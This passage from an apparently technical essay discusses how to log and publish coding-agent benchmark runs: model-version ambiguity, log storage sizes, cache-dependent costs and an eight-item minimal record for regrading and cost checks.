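The model name in a log may also fail to identify the exact version that ran. While building HAL, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without changing its name, and that gateways such as OpenRouter could serve differently compressed versions of the same model by default. Recording the date and the company that actually ran the model helps readers spot such differences, but it can't identify the exact version.

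Storing the text of logs is a smaller obstacle. At about four characters per token, the 40-step run takes 9.4 MB if the log saves every prompt in full. The prompts mostly repeat each other, so saving each piece of text once reduces this to about 0.4 MB. By the same estimate, the 2.5 billion tokens in HAL's logs would make about 10 GB of plain text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Copies of the machine's files take more room. *RippleCP* reports an average of 14 MB per compressed copy, so saving one after every step of the 40-step run would take 560 MB. Researchers who can't store that much could keep the starting container and the final patch, which are enough for regrading.

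### A minimal record

Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a template for a file that the harness writes automatically for each published result. The file records the benchmark, harness, model settings, costs and types of failure. They argue that automatic recording would improve disclosure more than stricter review would, because every gap they found was an omission rather than a false statement.

The template's one weakness for cost studies is that it has a single field for input tokens. At Opus prices, 2.36 million input tokens and 16,000 output tokens could cost $2.14 with a perfect cache or $12.20 without one. The template includes the dollar cost, but nobody can check that figure or update it to new prices without knowing how much of the input was cached.

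A minimal publishable record for a coding agent would add this split, along with the details needed for counting and regrading runs:

1. **Task:** benchmark version, task identifier, starting code and version of the grading program.
2. **Harness:** name, version, instructions, tools, limits and the digest of the container image.
3. **Model:** provider, requested and returned model names, settings actually sent and service tier.
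4. **Each model call:** start and end times, and tokens by type (fresh input, cache writes, cache reads and output), with missing values marked as missing.
5. **Each tool call:** name, arguments, result or error, start and end times, and the agent that made the call.
6. **Outcome:** final patch, test results and the reason the run stopped.
7. **Set of runs:** number planned, started, crashed and excluded, with the reasons, and whether each run was live or a replay.
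8. **Prices and omissions:** date of the price sheet, and a list of any text that the publisher removed or changed.
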